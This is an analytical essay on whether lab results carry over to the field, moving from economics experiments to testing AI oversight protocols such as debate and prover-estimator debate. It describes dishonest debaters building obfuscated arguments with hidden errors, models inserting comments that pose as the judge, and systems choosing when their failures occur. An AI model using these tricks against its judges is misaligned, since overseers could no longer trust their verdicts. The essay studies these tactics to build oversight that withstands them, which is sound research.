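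The main example is List's work with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, though the rules did not require it. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. There, dealers provided high-quality cards only when the buyer could have them graded and might come back.

Several other studies also suggest that behaviour in the laboratory can differ from behaviour outside it. In the dictator game, one participant receives $10 and decides how much to give to another. In one experiment, 22 of 48 people (46%) gave at least $3 under normal conditions, but only 12 of 77 (16%) did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that later data cast doubt on this result. In a field experiment, workers who received a gift from their employer worked harder for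 the first few hours but no harder over the following days. A one-hour laboratory session would have measured only the initial increase in effort.

Levitt and List concentrate on games with a strong moral element, and the moral term *M* drops out of their model when there is none. Their criticism therefore applies less to experiments on trading with a private clue than to experiments on hiding evidence from someone who relies on it, which has more moral weight. The senders in Farina and colleagues' urn experiment who avoided misleading the receiver might have behaved differently in a sales job with nobody watching. If so, laboratory studies of disclosure overestimate how honest senders are outside the laboratory.

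Colin Camerer replied by counting direct comparisons between laboratory and field. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) summarises the count. Laboratory and field results agreed in more than 20 of the loosely matched comparisons and differed in two. They clearly differed in one of the closely matched comparisons. Camerer also argues that experimenters can change most features of a laboratory study, such as the stakes or the participants, to make it resemble a particular setting.

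Coppock and Green (2015) found a rank correlation of 0.73 between laboratory and field effects in paired studies. A value of 1 would mean that the effects had the same order of size in both settings. They warn that researchers construct such pairs ad hoc and publish results selectively, which may distort the correlation. The same caution applies to Camerer's count, since loosely matched studies can differ in so many ways that a disagreement is easy to explain away.

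Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, think that much of this argument wrongly focuses on the size of effects. Most experimenters want to know whether a change raises or lowers some outcome, and few expect the effect to be the same size elsewhere. The size carries over only if the effect doesn't depend on anything else that differs between the laboratory and the outside world, while the direction carries over as long as those differences are too weak to reverse it. Levitt and List accept that the direction of laboratory findings probably generalises, so the two sides disagree mainly about size.

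Using students as subjects may also matter less than critics expect. Kessler and Vesterlund cite Guillaume Fréchette's review of 13 studies that compared students with professionals in standard laboratory games. The professionals came closer to the predictions of economic theory in only one study. This shows that expertise rarely makes people play a laboratory game more rationally, but it does not show how those professionals behave at work.

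### Rankings that reversed

The direction of an effect found in the laboratory does not always hold outside it. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid, whether or not they win. Theory and laboratory experiments indicated that charities would raise more money this way than with other methods, but two field studies found that contributions fell. Laboratory participants had to take part, whereas many potential donors in the field chose not to bid.

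A second reversal concerns Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it. Laboratory studies found that they raised less money than sealed-bid auctions, but a field study found that they raised more. The price fell by 0.75% to 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5% a day in the field. Elena Katok and Anthony Kwasnica later produced both rankings in the laboratory by changing how fast the price fell.

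Kessler and Vesterlund blame the original designs for leaving out something important, rather than the laboratory itself. They know of no case in which the differences that Levitt and List emphasise, such as scrutiny, reversed the direction of an effect. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but a charity that had chosen its auction based on the first experiments would still have relied on a ranking that was wrong for its purposes. The Dutch auction result suggests, as a precaution, listing the known differences between the experiment and its intended use, then varying each in the laboratory to see whether the ranking changes.

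### Prices in the laboratory and in real prediction markets

Laboratory markets have a mixed record of pooling information. Galanis notes that Page and Siemroth used data from 664 markets in five studies to estimate that prices reflect less than half of traders' private information. Prediction markets outside the laboratory seem more successful.

The longest record comes from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade small sums on election results. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared market prices with 964 polls over the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien objected that a poll measures opinion on the day and is not a forecast. Once they adjusted the polls for the usual change in opinion before an election, the polls did better than the market.

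Companies have run prediction markets among their own employees. At Hewlett-Packard, Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott used a market to forecast sales, and it came closer than the official forecast in six of the eight cases where they could compare the two. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company, and found that the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of the companies' experts. Prices at Google were too optimistic, but such biases generally shrank as traders gained experience and weaker traders left. A 2026 study that Galanis cites found that prices on Kalshi, a public exchange, predicted US inflation and growth figures at least as well as professional forecasters.

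These successes do not contradict the laboratory finding, because beating a rival forecast is much easier than reaching the ideal posterior. Take the earlier example of a market whose price reflects 47% of its traders' private information. The expected squared errors are:

| Forecast | Probability of Yes | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Public information only | 50% | 0.250 |
| Market price | 64% | 0.186 |
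| All private clues pooled | 80% | 0.160 |

This market cuts the error of the public forecast by 26%, about as much as the best result in the three companies, but it leaves out more than half of what its traders know. Someone who had only the final outcomes would judge the market a success without noticing the missing information. Corgnet and colleagues quote the economist Eugene Fama's admission that "market efficiency per se is not testable" in real markets.

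Evidence from real markets fits the laboratory finding about market design. Most successful prediction markets resemble series D, with a share for each possible answer and the same payment to every holder of the winning share. This is only suggestive, because nobody has randomly assigned these features to real markets.

Real markets also differ from the usual laboratory market in who holds the information. A 2024 study by Peter Bossaerts and colleagues, which Galanis describes, used trading behaviour to identify informed traders in field prediction markets. It found that they were a small minority and that markets that included them forecast better. In Plott and Sunder's markets, every trader had a useful clue. A laboratory market in which most traders have no useful information would resemble real markets more closely.

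Another difference is that real traders often cannot see each other's prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, tested this in the laboratory with 216 students. Traders in one market knew that one state was impossible, and traders in a separate market knew that another was. Only intermediaries, who had no information of their own, could trade in both. Prices still moved to the true state once traders had some experience, so traders can pool information without all trading in the same market. These markets also had both features of series D.

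### Prices that somebody wants to move

Market prices are less useful as verdicts if an interested party can manipulate them. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter gave some traders an extra reward for raising the price. The other traders compensated by changing the prices they would accept, and the manipulators did not make prices less accurate. But these prices were not very accurate to begin with. Corgnet and colleagues list the experiment among several in which markets with a single security produced inaccurate prices.

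Early field evidence also suggested that the effects of manipulating a betting market fade quickly. Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen horses at a racetrack and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds had apparently vanished within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where people bet with a platform currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They assigned 817 markets at random to three groups. In one they bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by five percentage points, in another they bought enough "no" shares to lower it by five, and in the third they did nothing. This created a gap of ten points between the "yes" and "no" groups, which shrank slowly:

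| Time after the bet | Gap between the groups (points) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Moving a price cost at most 200 units of the currency, which the researchers could buy for $2, because they excluded any market in which the bet would have cost more.

A week after the researchers moved prices, they had returned 33% of the way in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in smaller ones. Prices had returned 47% of the way where Metaculus, another forecasting site, covered the same question, and 23% elsewhere. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.056 and p = 0.096), and the researchers did not randomly assign market size. In a follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, they moved prices by four points at an average cost of about $16. Prices in the "yes" group remained higher on each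 of the six days with full data.

The field and laboratory results need not conflict, because Hanson and colleagues measured accuracy, while Rasooly and Rozzi measured whether a shift in price persists. If the upward and downward effects were equal, the 5.6-point gap at 60 days means that each price was about 2.8 points from where it would otherwise have been. If the original price had been exactly right, this shift would add only 0.028², or 0.0008, to the expected squared error, which no laboratory experiment of ordinary size could detect. The shift could still matter to someone who acts whenever the price passes 50%, and Rasooly and Rozzi think that a manipulator who bet repeatedly could have a larger effect than they did with one trade.

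This weakens Kessler and Vesterlund's further argument that an effect that fails to appear under controlled laboratory conditions is unlikely to appear in a more complicated setting. The argument is plausible for large effects, but a laboratory experiment with a few dozen markets can easily miss a small one.

The laboratory evidence on manipulation was also mixed. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them. Anyone who knew only the 2006 experiment would have been more confident than the laboratory evidence as a whole justified.

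Manipulation can do harm without moving the price. In a laboratory experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers chose policies after seeing market prices. They made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present, and they also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment had no one in the managers' role, so it cannot show whether real decision makers react the same way.

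Traders outside the laboratory can also change the event they are betting on. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) reports a study of five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin at Polymarket, a prediction market. Researchers from Stanford University and Singapore Management University found unusual bitcoin trading when the bets settled, including brief price manipulation that gave some traders an unfair advantage. Traders in most laboratory markets cannot change the event, because the experimenter draws the outcome.

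### Silence about bad news

Theories of verifiable messages predict that people will treat silence as bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in the laboratory. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess, and the sender earned more when the guess was high. Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too high when the sender stayed silent.

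Food labels provide a comparable case outside the laboratory. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, producers of salad dressing could choose whether to use them. Alan Mathios found that every low-fat dressing in a set of supermarkets had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not. Once labels were compulsory, sales of the dressings with the most fat fell significantly, which suggests that shoppers had not realised that a missing label implied more fat.

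The evidence is weaker than it first looks because the unlabelled dressings varied in fat content. Even a perfectly suspicious shopper could infer only their average, so the new labels would still have moved some sales from the fattest dressings to the others. But if shoppers had been that suspicious, producers of the moderately fatty dressings would have gained by labelling them voluntarily, and most did not.

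Restaurant hygiene grades show a different pattern. In 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona began letting restaurants choose whether to publish their grade, from A to D. Benjamin Bederson and colleagues found that only 58% of inspections led to a published grade. Restaurants with poor results usually kept quiet, as in the laboratory. But among those with an A, the best were less likely to publish than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants could rely on their reputation and stayed silent to set themselves apart from those that needed to prove their quality. A customer who always took silence as a sign of poor hygiene would have misjudged these restaurants. Senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment could not stay silent for this reason, because receivers knew nothing about them except the number or the silence.

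In the most famous hygiene study, Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in restaurant windows in 1998. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data and found the same apparent fall in other Southern California counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across the region before the cards were introduced. A mismatch between laboratory and field results may therefore be due to an error in the field study.

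The film industry offers one of the few comparisons of how large an effect is inside and outside the laboratory. Distributors sometimes withhold a film from critics before its release, usually because it is bad. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that such films earned more at the US box office than similar films that critics had reviewed. They used these earnings to estimate how many steps of strategic reasoning filmgoers perform, and the result was close to estimates from laboratory games. This agreement depends on their model of how filmgoers think, and the earnings alone are not enough to confirm that model.

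### Testing one design before using it

A laboratory experiment can test a specific design that somebody intends to use, rather than a general principle. Plott did this for the radio licence auctions that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began in 1994. Companies could bid for many licences at once over a series of rounds, and bidding on all of them stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. This let a company that needed neighbouring regions adjust its plans as prices changed. Economic theory supported the general idea but could not show whether the detailed rules and the software would work together.

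In Plott's view, such a testbed should show whether a design does what its designers intended, and whether it does so for the reasons they gave. The experimenters decided how much each licence was worth to each bidder, so they could calculate the best possible allocation and compare the result with it. John Ledyard, David Porter and Antonio Rangel used the same method to compare several kinds of auction, including sales of one licence at a time. According to Kessler and Vesterlund, these experimenters expected the general principles of behaviour to hold in the real sale, but not the sizes of the effects they measured.

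The experiments showed that people with money at stake could use the rules, and they exposed faults while these were still easy to fix. They could not establish that the chosen design was the best one for the real sale, because the FCC did not sell the same licences under a second set of rules and nobody outside the companies knew what each licence was worth to them. The auctions raised billions of dollars, but this does not show how much another design would have raised or whether the licences went to the companies that could use them best.

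Some of the problems that followed came from features the laboratory lacked. In an auction that began in 1996, US West and McLeod were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. US West then outbid McLeod for licences in Iowa with bids that ended in 378. McLeod could read this as a threat, and stopped bidding for Rochester. The FCC later restricted bids to preset amounts. In another auction, small companies could pay for their licences in instalments over ten years, and some of the largest winners went bankrupt before paying what they had promised. Such problems are unlikely in an experiment where the bidders are strangers and the experimenter settles all accounts the same afternoon.

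### What carried over, and how strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the direction of effects and weakest for their size:

| Type of result | Evidence that it carried over | Evidence that it did not | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | More than 20 loosely matched comparisons agreed; shoppers, like laboratory receivers, doubted silence too little | Three of the comparisons that Camerer counted differed | Researchers chose the comparisons ad hoc |
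| Ranking of designs | Successful prediction markets share the features that worked best in the laboratory | Charity auctions and Dutch auctions reversed | Few designs have had a fair trial in both settings |
| Failure modes | People neglect missing evidence in both settings; some laboratory manipulators also succeeded | Laboratories missed coded bids, unpaid bids and trading in the underlying asset | Nobody can count the failures that remain undiscovered |
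| Size | Filmgoers' estimated reasoning was close to laboratory estimates | The effect of a gift on workers' effort faded within hours | Very few direct comparisons exist |

Unlike the other three, a failure mode can be useful to know about even if it is uncommon. One experiment in which receivers trust a silent sender is enough to show that designers should guard against that error, even if it is half as large outside the laboratory. Not finding a fault in the laboratory is much weaker evidence that it won't occur outside. The spectrum auction experiments uncovered some faults, but they did not reveal that a bidder might signal to a rival through the last digits of its bids, as one later did with bids ending in 378.

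## Arguing from a designed test to real oversight

The most serious objection to drawing conclusions about real oversight from designed tests is that the tests usually model a judge who lacks evidence. In real oversight, the judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning from it to the answer. A protocol that is good at getting evidence to the judge may do nothing to help the judge follow that reasoning.

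### A judge who has everything and cannot follow it

Suppose an AI system gives a judge a 500-page proof that includes every definition and step. The ideal posterior is either 0% or 100%, because someone who reasons without error would know whether the proof is valid. A judge who gets lost on page 40 might report a 60% chance that it is. If we divide this shortfall into the part caused by information never sent and the part caused by information misread, all of it counts as misreading. That is correct but not very useful, because reminding the judge to ask who selected the evidence will not help them follow the proof.

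Bayes' rule assumes that people see every logical consequence of what they know. This is nearly true with five cards, but not with a long proof, where working out those consequences is the whole task.

Debate is supposed to help by leading the judge to one small step that anyone can check. In the prime-counting example, Bob could always point to the half of the range that contained Alice's mistake, but only because he played flawlessly. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates between people on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater can often build an "obfuscated argument", which has a fatal error that neither side can find.

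They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell which claim is false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range.

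Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular argument would fool a judge, because it looks so different from the honest one. The physics problems worried them more. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the problems they were studying, and the honest arguments were long and fragile too. Some honest arguments had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how general the problem is.

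Their recipe in formal logic shows how easily a debater can hide an error. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the debater doesn't know which. Each can be split again in a similar way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 statements is false.

An experimenter can build a test of this. Half of the arguments contain 1,024 true statements, and the other half contain one false statement in a random place. The judge has time to check 100. If all 100 turn out to be true, the probability that the argument is sound is

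1 / (1 + 924/1,024) = 53%

A judge who searches a tenth of the argument and reports 90% confidence has badly overrated that search. This test reproduces the difficulty of searching a long argument, but not the difficulty of a step the judge cannot follow, because each statement is easy to understand once the judge looks at it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw:

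1. The prover answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the exchange repeats until a person can judge what is left.

The prover gains the size of the estimator's error if it names the direction of that error correctly, and loses the same amount if it names the wrong direction. Before the final round, the estimator's new estimates are used in place of the truth, so the prover is rewarded for predicting inconsistencies.

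A false argument might have ten steps, one of them wrong, with neither side knowing which. Under the older rules, the honest debater had to pick out the wrong step and had a one in ten chance of doing so. Under the newer rules, the estimator can say that each step is 90% likely to be right. If the prover picks a step and says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so its average gain is zero.

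Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and keeps the prover's average gain close to what its correct answers earn. Their proof constructs this estimator using the true answers at every step, which nobody could do in practice, so it does not provide a way to train one.

An honest prover has a harder time with long arguments. Suppose all 1,000 steps of a proof are right. The estimator can give each step a 99.9% probability of being right, which is consistent with one step being wrong, and so maintain that the theorem is false. The prover gains only 0.001 by challenging a step.

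The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If every subclaim's probability is off by at most ε, the chance of overturning the conclusion must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For the proof, ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that an argument concludes a drug works because 600 of 900 studies found that it does. Critics would have to overturn 150 of the 600, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study's probability is off by at most 0.1 percentage points, the chance of overturning the conclusion is at most 0.4%.

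Stability also affects how many debates training requires. If each debate has *d* rounds, a trainer needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates to see a useful difference in reward. For three-round debates, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about 1,000 if ρ is 10.

The assumption matters for usefulness but not for safety, because if a prover can offer only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use the new protocol only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. The first version of their paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which members of the team corrected in a July 2026 revision.

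This reply only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't help with a fragile argument that no computer can check. But it does make a vague worry about reasoning testable. An experimenter can use the same signals to support one conclusion that needs a majority of them and another that needs all of them. The theory predicts that the protocol will accept sound arguments for the first kind of conclusion and often reject sound arguments for the second.

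The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends this kind of test in its May 2025 research agenda. When nobody can grade the final answers, researchers can still argue from theory that a method will scale, then check the argument's assumptions by experiment. The agenda lists two open questions of this kind: whether instability is a problem in practice, and whether obfuscated arguments emerge in AI debates.

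### No agreed prior and no fixed meaning

In a designed test, the experimenter tells participants the prior probability, such as that one box in five is red, but engineers judging whether a new program is safe have to choose their own. Suppose one engineer starts at 90% and another at 50%, and a debate produces evidence that is nine times as likely if the program is unsafe. The first engineer should end at 50% and the second at 10%. They disagree even though neither has made a mistake, so there is no single ideal posterior to compare them with.

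Judges who start with different priors should still move by the same amount in log-odds, here ln 9 or about 2.2. An experimenter can therefore give judges different priors, or none, and score how far they move. This handles disagreement about priors. On real questions people also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is, and we cannot use a designed test to find out who is right about that.

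Language causes a different problem because a free-form statement, unlike a card that reads "red" or "blue", can be ambiguous. A debater can make such a statement early and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. Barnes and Christiano saw this in their experiments. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no access to the rest of the debate, and quote any contradiction to the judge. With human debaters, a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

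An experimenter can measure the damage done by vague wording by keeping the signals fixed and changing only how debaters report them. In one version the debater shows a number from 1 to 100, and in the other it describes the number in words such as "fairly high". Any extra loss in the second version comes from the wording. Open-ended requests, such as drafting a contract, are a harder case because nobody can list the possible answers and give each a probability. The nearest designed question is whether a particular draft contains a fault.

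### Failures that the system can choose

Debaters trained to win look for whatever beats the judge. For example, some models inserted comments posing as the judge. A designed test with prompted debaters will miss many of these tricks. Training debaters inside the test would expose some of them, but cards offer fewer loopholes than essays or computer programs.

An average error rate can also be misleading. UK AISI point out that learning theory usually treats a method's remaining failures as random, while an advanced system might control when they happen. A protocol that is right 99% of the time makes about 100 mistakes in 10,000 uses, and it matters a great deal whether the system can choose in which uses they occur.

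The five-signal consultancy shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the consultant also knows the right answer and can choose which of ten rounds to bring to the judge. In 93% of cases, at least one of the ten lets it show two signals for a false answer. A judge who had learned from random rounds that an answer backed by two signals is right 67% of the time would now be wrong nearly every time. Any designed test could easily run the same protocol both on random rounds and on rounds the consultant picks.

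### Judges who already trust the system

Judges may also have made up their minds before the protocol begins. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability before seeing GPT-4's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

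The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose more for right answers. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model.

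Some of this could be sound reasoning. Suppose research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts at 75% and finds nothing should rise to

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 81%

Across all the wrong answers, however, average confidence should fall from 75% to 57%, because it drops to zero whenever the research exposes the answer as wrong. In the experiment it rose. Either participants overrated a fruitless search, as *Confirmation Bias* suggests, or the online sources were misleading on those questions. Everybody saw the same 12 wrong answers, so a few misleading sources could have raised the average. A designed version could replace the internet with a stack of cards that has a known chance of exposing a wrong answer, which would distinguish the two explanations.

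Recchia and colleagues also re-examined conversations from the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. Those who sent none did best. This suggests that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy stops improving on the model's answers once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern doesn't prove that people did this, since easy questions may simply need fewer messages.

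Reading both sides may help somewhat. An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes another experiment, in which half of the 192 participants read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This made them more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but the protocol had no overall advantage.

### People and AI models make different mistakes

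Much of the evidence on how groups use scattered information comes from students, while many oversight protocols would use AI models in some or all of the roles. In *LLM TRADING*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared students with AI models in a market known for producing bubbles. Traders could hold cash, which earned 5% per period, or shares, which each paid 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability. After 30 periods, each share was worth 14. The average payment of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout, and every trader could work this out.

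Nineteen groups of people traded in this market, and so did groups of 20 copies of a single AI model:

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| People (average price) | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

Henning and colleagues still classed three of the six models, GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large, as closest to the human pattern, because their prices formed small bubbles. They conclude that AI traders should not stand in for people in such experiments. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the traders had no separate pieces of information to combine, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would share information. It shows that a known human error, such as chasing a rising price, may be much weaker in an AI model.

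Judges differ as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy, where their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The title is too strong for the AI results, which were mixed. In one test, the researchers told half of the AI judges to start from a correct belief about the general topic and half from a mistaken one:

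| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% |

Only the last two gains were statistically significant. Among judges who started from a mistaken belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. Some of these judges may have just been following their instructions, which told them both to keep to a point of view and to abandon it for a strong enough reason. A designed test avoids this conflict by giving the prior as a number.

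Several copies of one model are also a poor substitute for several judges. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct view 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, they gave up a correct view 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also had more varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain the difference.

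A designed test should therefore use the participants who will do the real work. If people will judge the real debates, people should also judge the cards in the test. If the judge model changes, a new test is needed.

### Synthetic scalable oversight

A 2026 proposal called synthetic scalable oversight tries to model arguments directly, instead of evidence. It represents a question as a network of claims. Links between the claims record how the judge would see them, for example as supporting or contradicting each other. The truth is defined as what the judge would conclude after seeing every possible argument in the network. A debate reveals only some of the claims, and the judge draws a conclusion from those.

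Suppose a judge starts at 50% on a claim. Two arguments for the claim would each double its odds, and one argument against would divide them by six. With all three, the odds are 2 × 2/6, or 0.67 to 1, which is 40%. If each debater may present only one argument, the odds are 2/6 and the judge ends at 25%, which is 15 points too low.

This definition of truth works like the ideal posterior, with arguments in place of signals, but there is no separate correct answer to check it against. If the judge wrongly thinks that one claim supports another, the mistake becomes part of the "truth", and no debate in the network can reveal it. The simulated judge is also naive, like the one in the five-signal example.

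The networks are randomly generated, so they can be any size. This is their main advantage, because a protocol that works with 20 arguments may fail with 20,000, and labelled questions that large would be hard to find. The networks also need to resemble real ones. The developers suggest basing their properties on existing collections of mathematics, or on the many statements a language model can generate about a question. Existing collections leave out a lot, including useless theorems, which mathematicians don't record. In a network without useless theorems, rewarding agents for any proof at all would look like a good rule.

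So far, the developers have tested the method only on mathematics. In these tests, the network consists of theorems, some of which are targets, and links indicate how much one theorem helps to prove another. Agents try to prove theorems, think of new ones, estimate which are true, and decide what to publish. Each agent is a neural network with fewer than 10,000 parameters that cannot read or write, so dozens of training runs take minutes on eight graphics processors.

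The developers then searched through about 4,000 ways of rewarding the agents. Under the best one, agents solved targets faster than under a shared team reward, a prediction market or a bounty for every proof. This is evidence that the search can find good reward rules for its own simulated world. Nobody has yet connected the trained agents to language models to see whether the advantage survives on real theorems. The winning rule is a small neural network, which makes it hard to interpret. The experiment also measured how quickly agents found proofs, not whether a judge reaches the right verdict.

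The debate models are still proposals. In the simplest, two agents take turns revealing claims, and training rewards each for moving the judge towards its side. A more elaborate version would also search for the rules of debate, and might rediscover something like prover-estimator debate. A third would let agents run simulated experiments within a budget, and score them on how well they predict the results of other experiments, with a penalty for the experiments they run.

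The simplest debate model would not answer the objection about reasoning power. Its debaters know every argument, so there are no flaws that both miss, and its judge calculates without error. The developers could relax the first assumption by making some arguments hard to think of, as they did with theorems. They say the most important next step is to check whether simulated debates rank protocols in the same order as debates in ordinary language. Designed tests with cards need the same check.

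### A bridging study

A bridging study would compare five protocols: an unaided judge, consultancy with an assigned side, consultancy in which the consultant chooses its side, ordinary debate and prover-estimator debate. The researchers would first rank them in designed structures. They would then publish a prediction of how the protocols will rank on labelled questions, with the same models and judges, before testing them on those questions.

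Five protocols can be ranked in 120 ways, so a random guess would get the whole order right 0.8% of the time. It would get the order right, or wrong only by swapping two neighbours, 4.2% of the time. A study of five protocols can therefore have one such swap and still give a result that is unlikely to be luck. With four protocols, only a perfect match would be as unlikely (1 in 24, also 4.2%). The researchers should run enough rounds to separate neighbouring protocols, and say beforehand how they will treat ties.

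One prediction will not cover every task, because labelled tests have shown that the advantage of debate depends on whether the judge can see the evidence. The researchers should use a structure with hidden cards to predict results on stories the judge has not read, and one with visible evidence and a long chain of steps to predict results on computer programs.

Between the cards and the labelled questions, they add one realistic feature at a time:

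| Feature added | What the experimenter can still calculate |
|---|---|
| Debaters describe their signals in their own words | The ideal posterior |
| Judges receive different priors, or none | How far each judge should move |
| The judge sees the AI system's answer first | The ideal posterior, if the system's error rate is known |
| The judge has all the evidence but can check only some of the steps | The right probability after a given number of checks |
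| Training rewards the debaters for winning | The ideal posterior, and what an ideal reader would infer from the new strategies |

Each version should differ from the basic test in only one respect, and a final version should combine all the differences. If the ranking changes when debaters start to use their own words, researchers can trace the problem to that change. Experimental economists used this method to explain the reversed ranking of Dutch auctions.

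Several results would count against the method. The clearest is a predicted ranking of protocols that fits the labelled results no better than chance, on tests large enough to tell the protocols apart. The method would also fail if it predicted no better than something that takes less work, such as a small labelled pilot or the guesses of a few debate researchers. A repair that works only on cards would be another bad sign. For example, instructions might bring judges close to the ideal reader in the designed test but leave their accuracy on labelled questions unchanged.

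The predictions might well hold for hidden stories and fail for computer programs. Designed tests could then guide the choice of protocol for judges who lack evidence, but should not be used to choose one for judges who cannot follow the reasoning. Even if all the predictions held, the result would apply only to tasks that somebody can mark. UK AISI warn that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually favourable to alignment methods, and so hide the failures that matter most.
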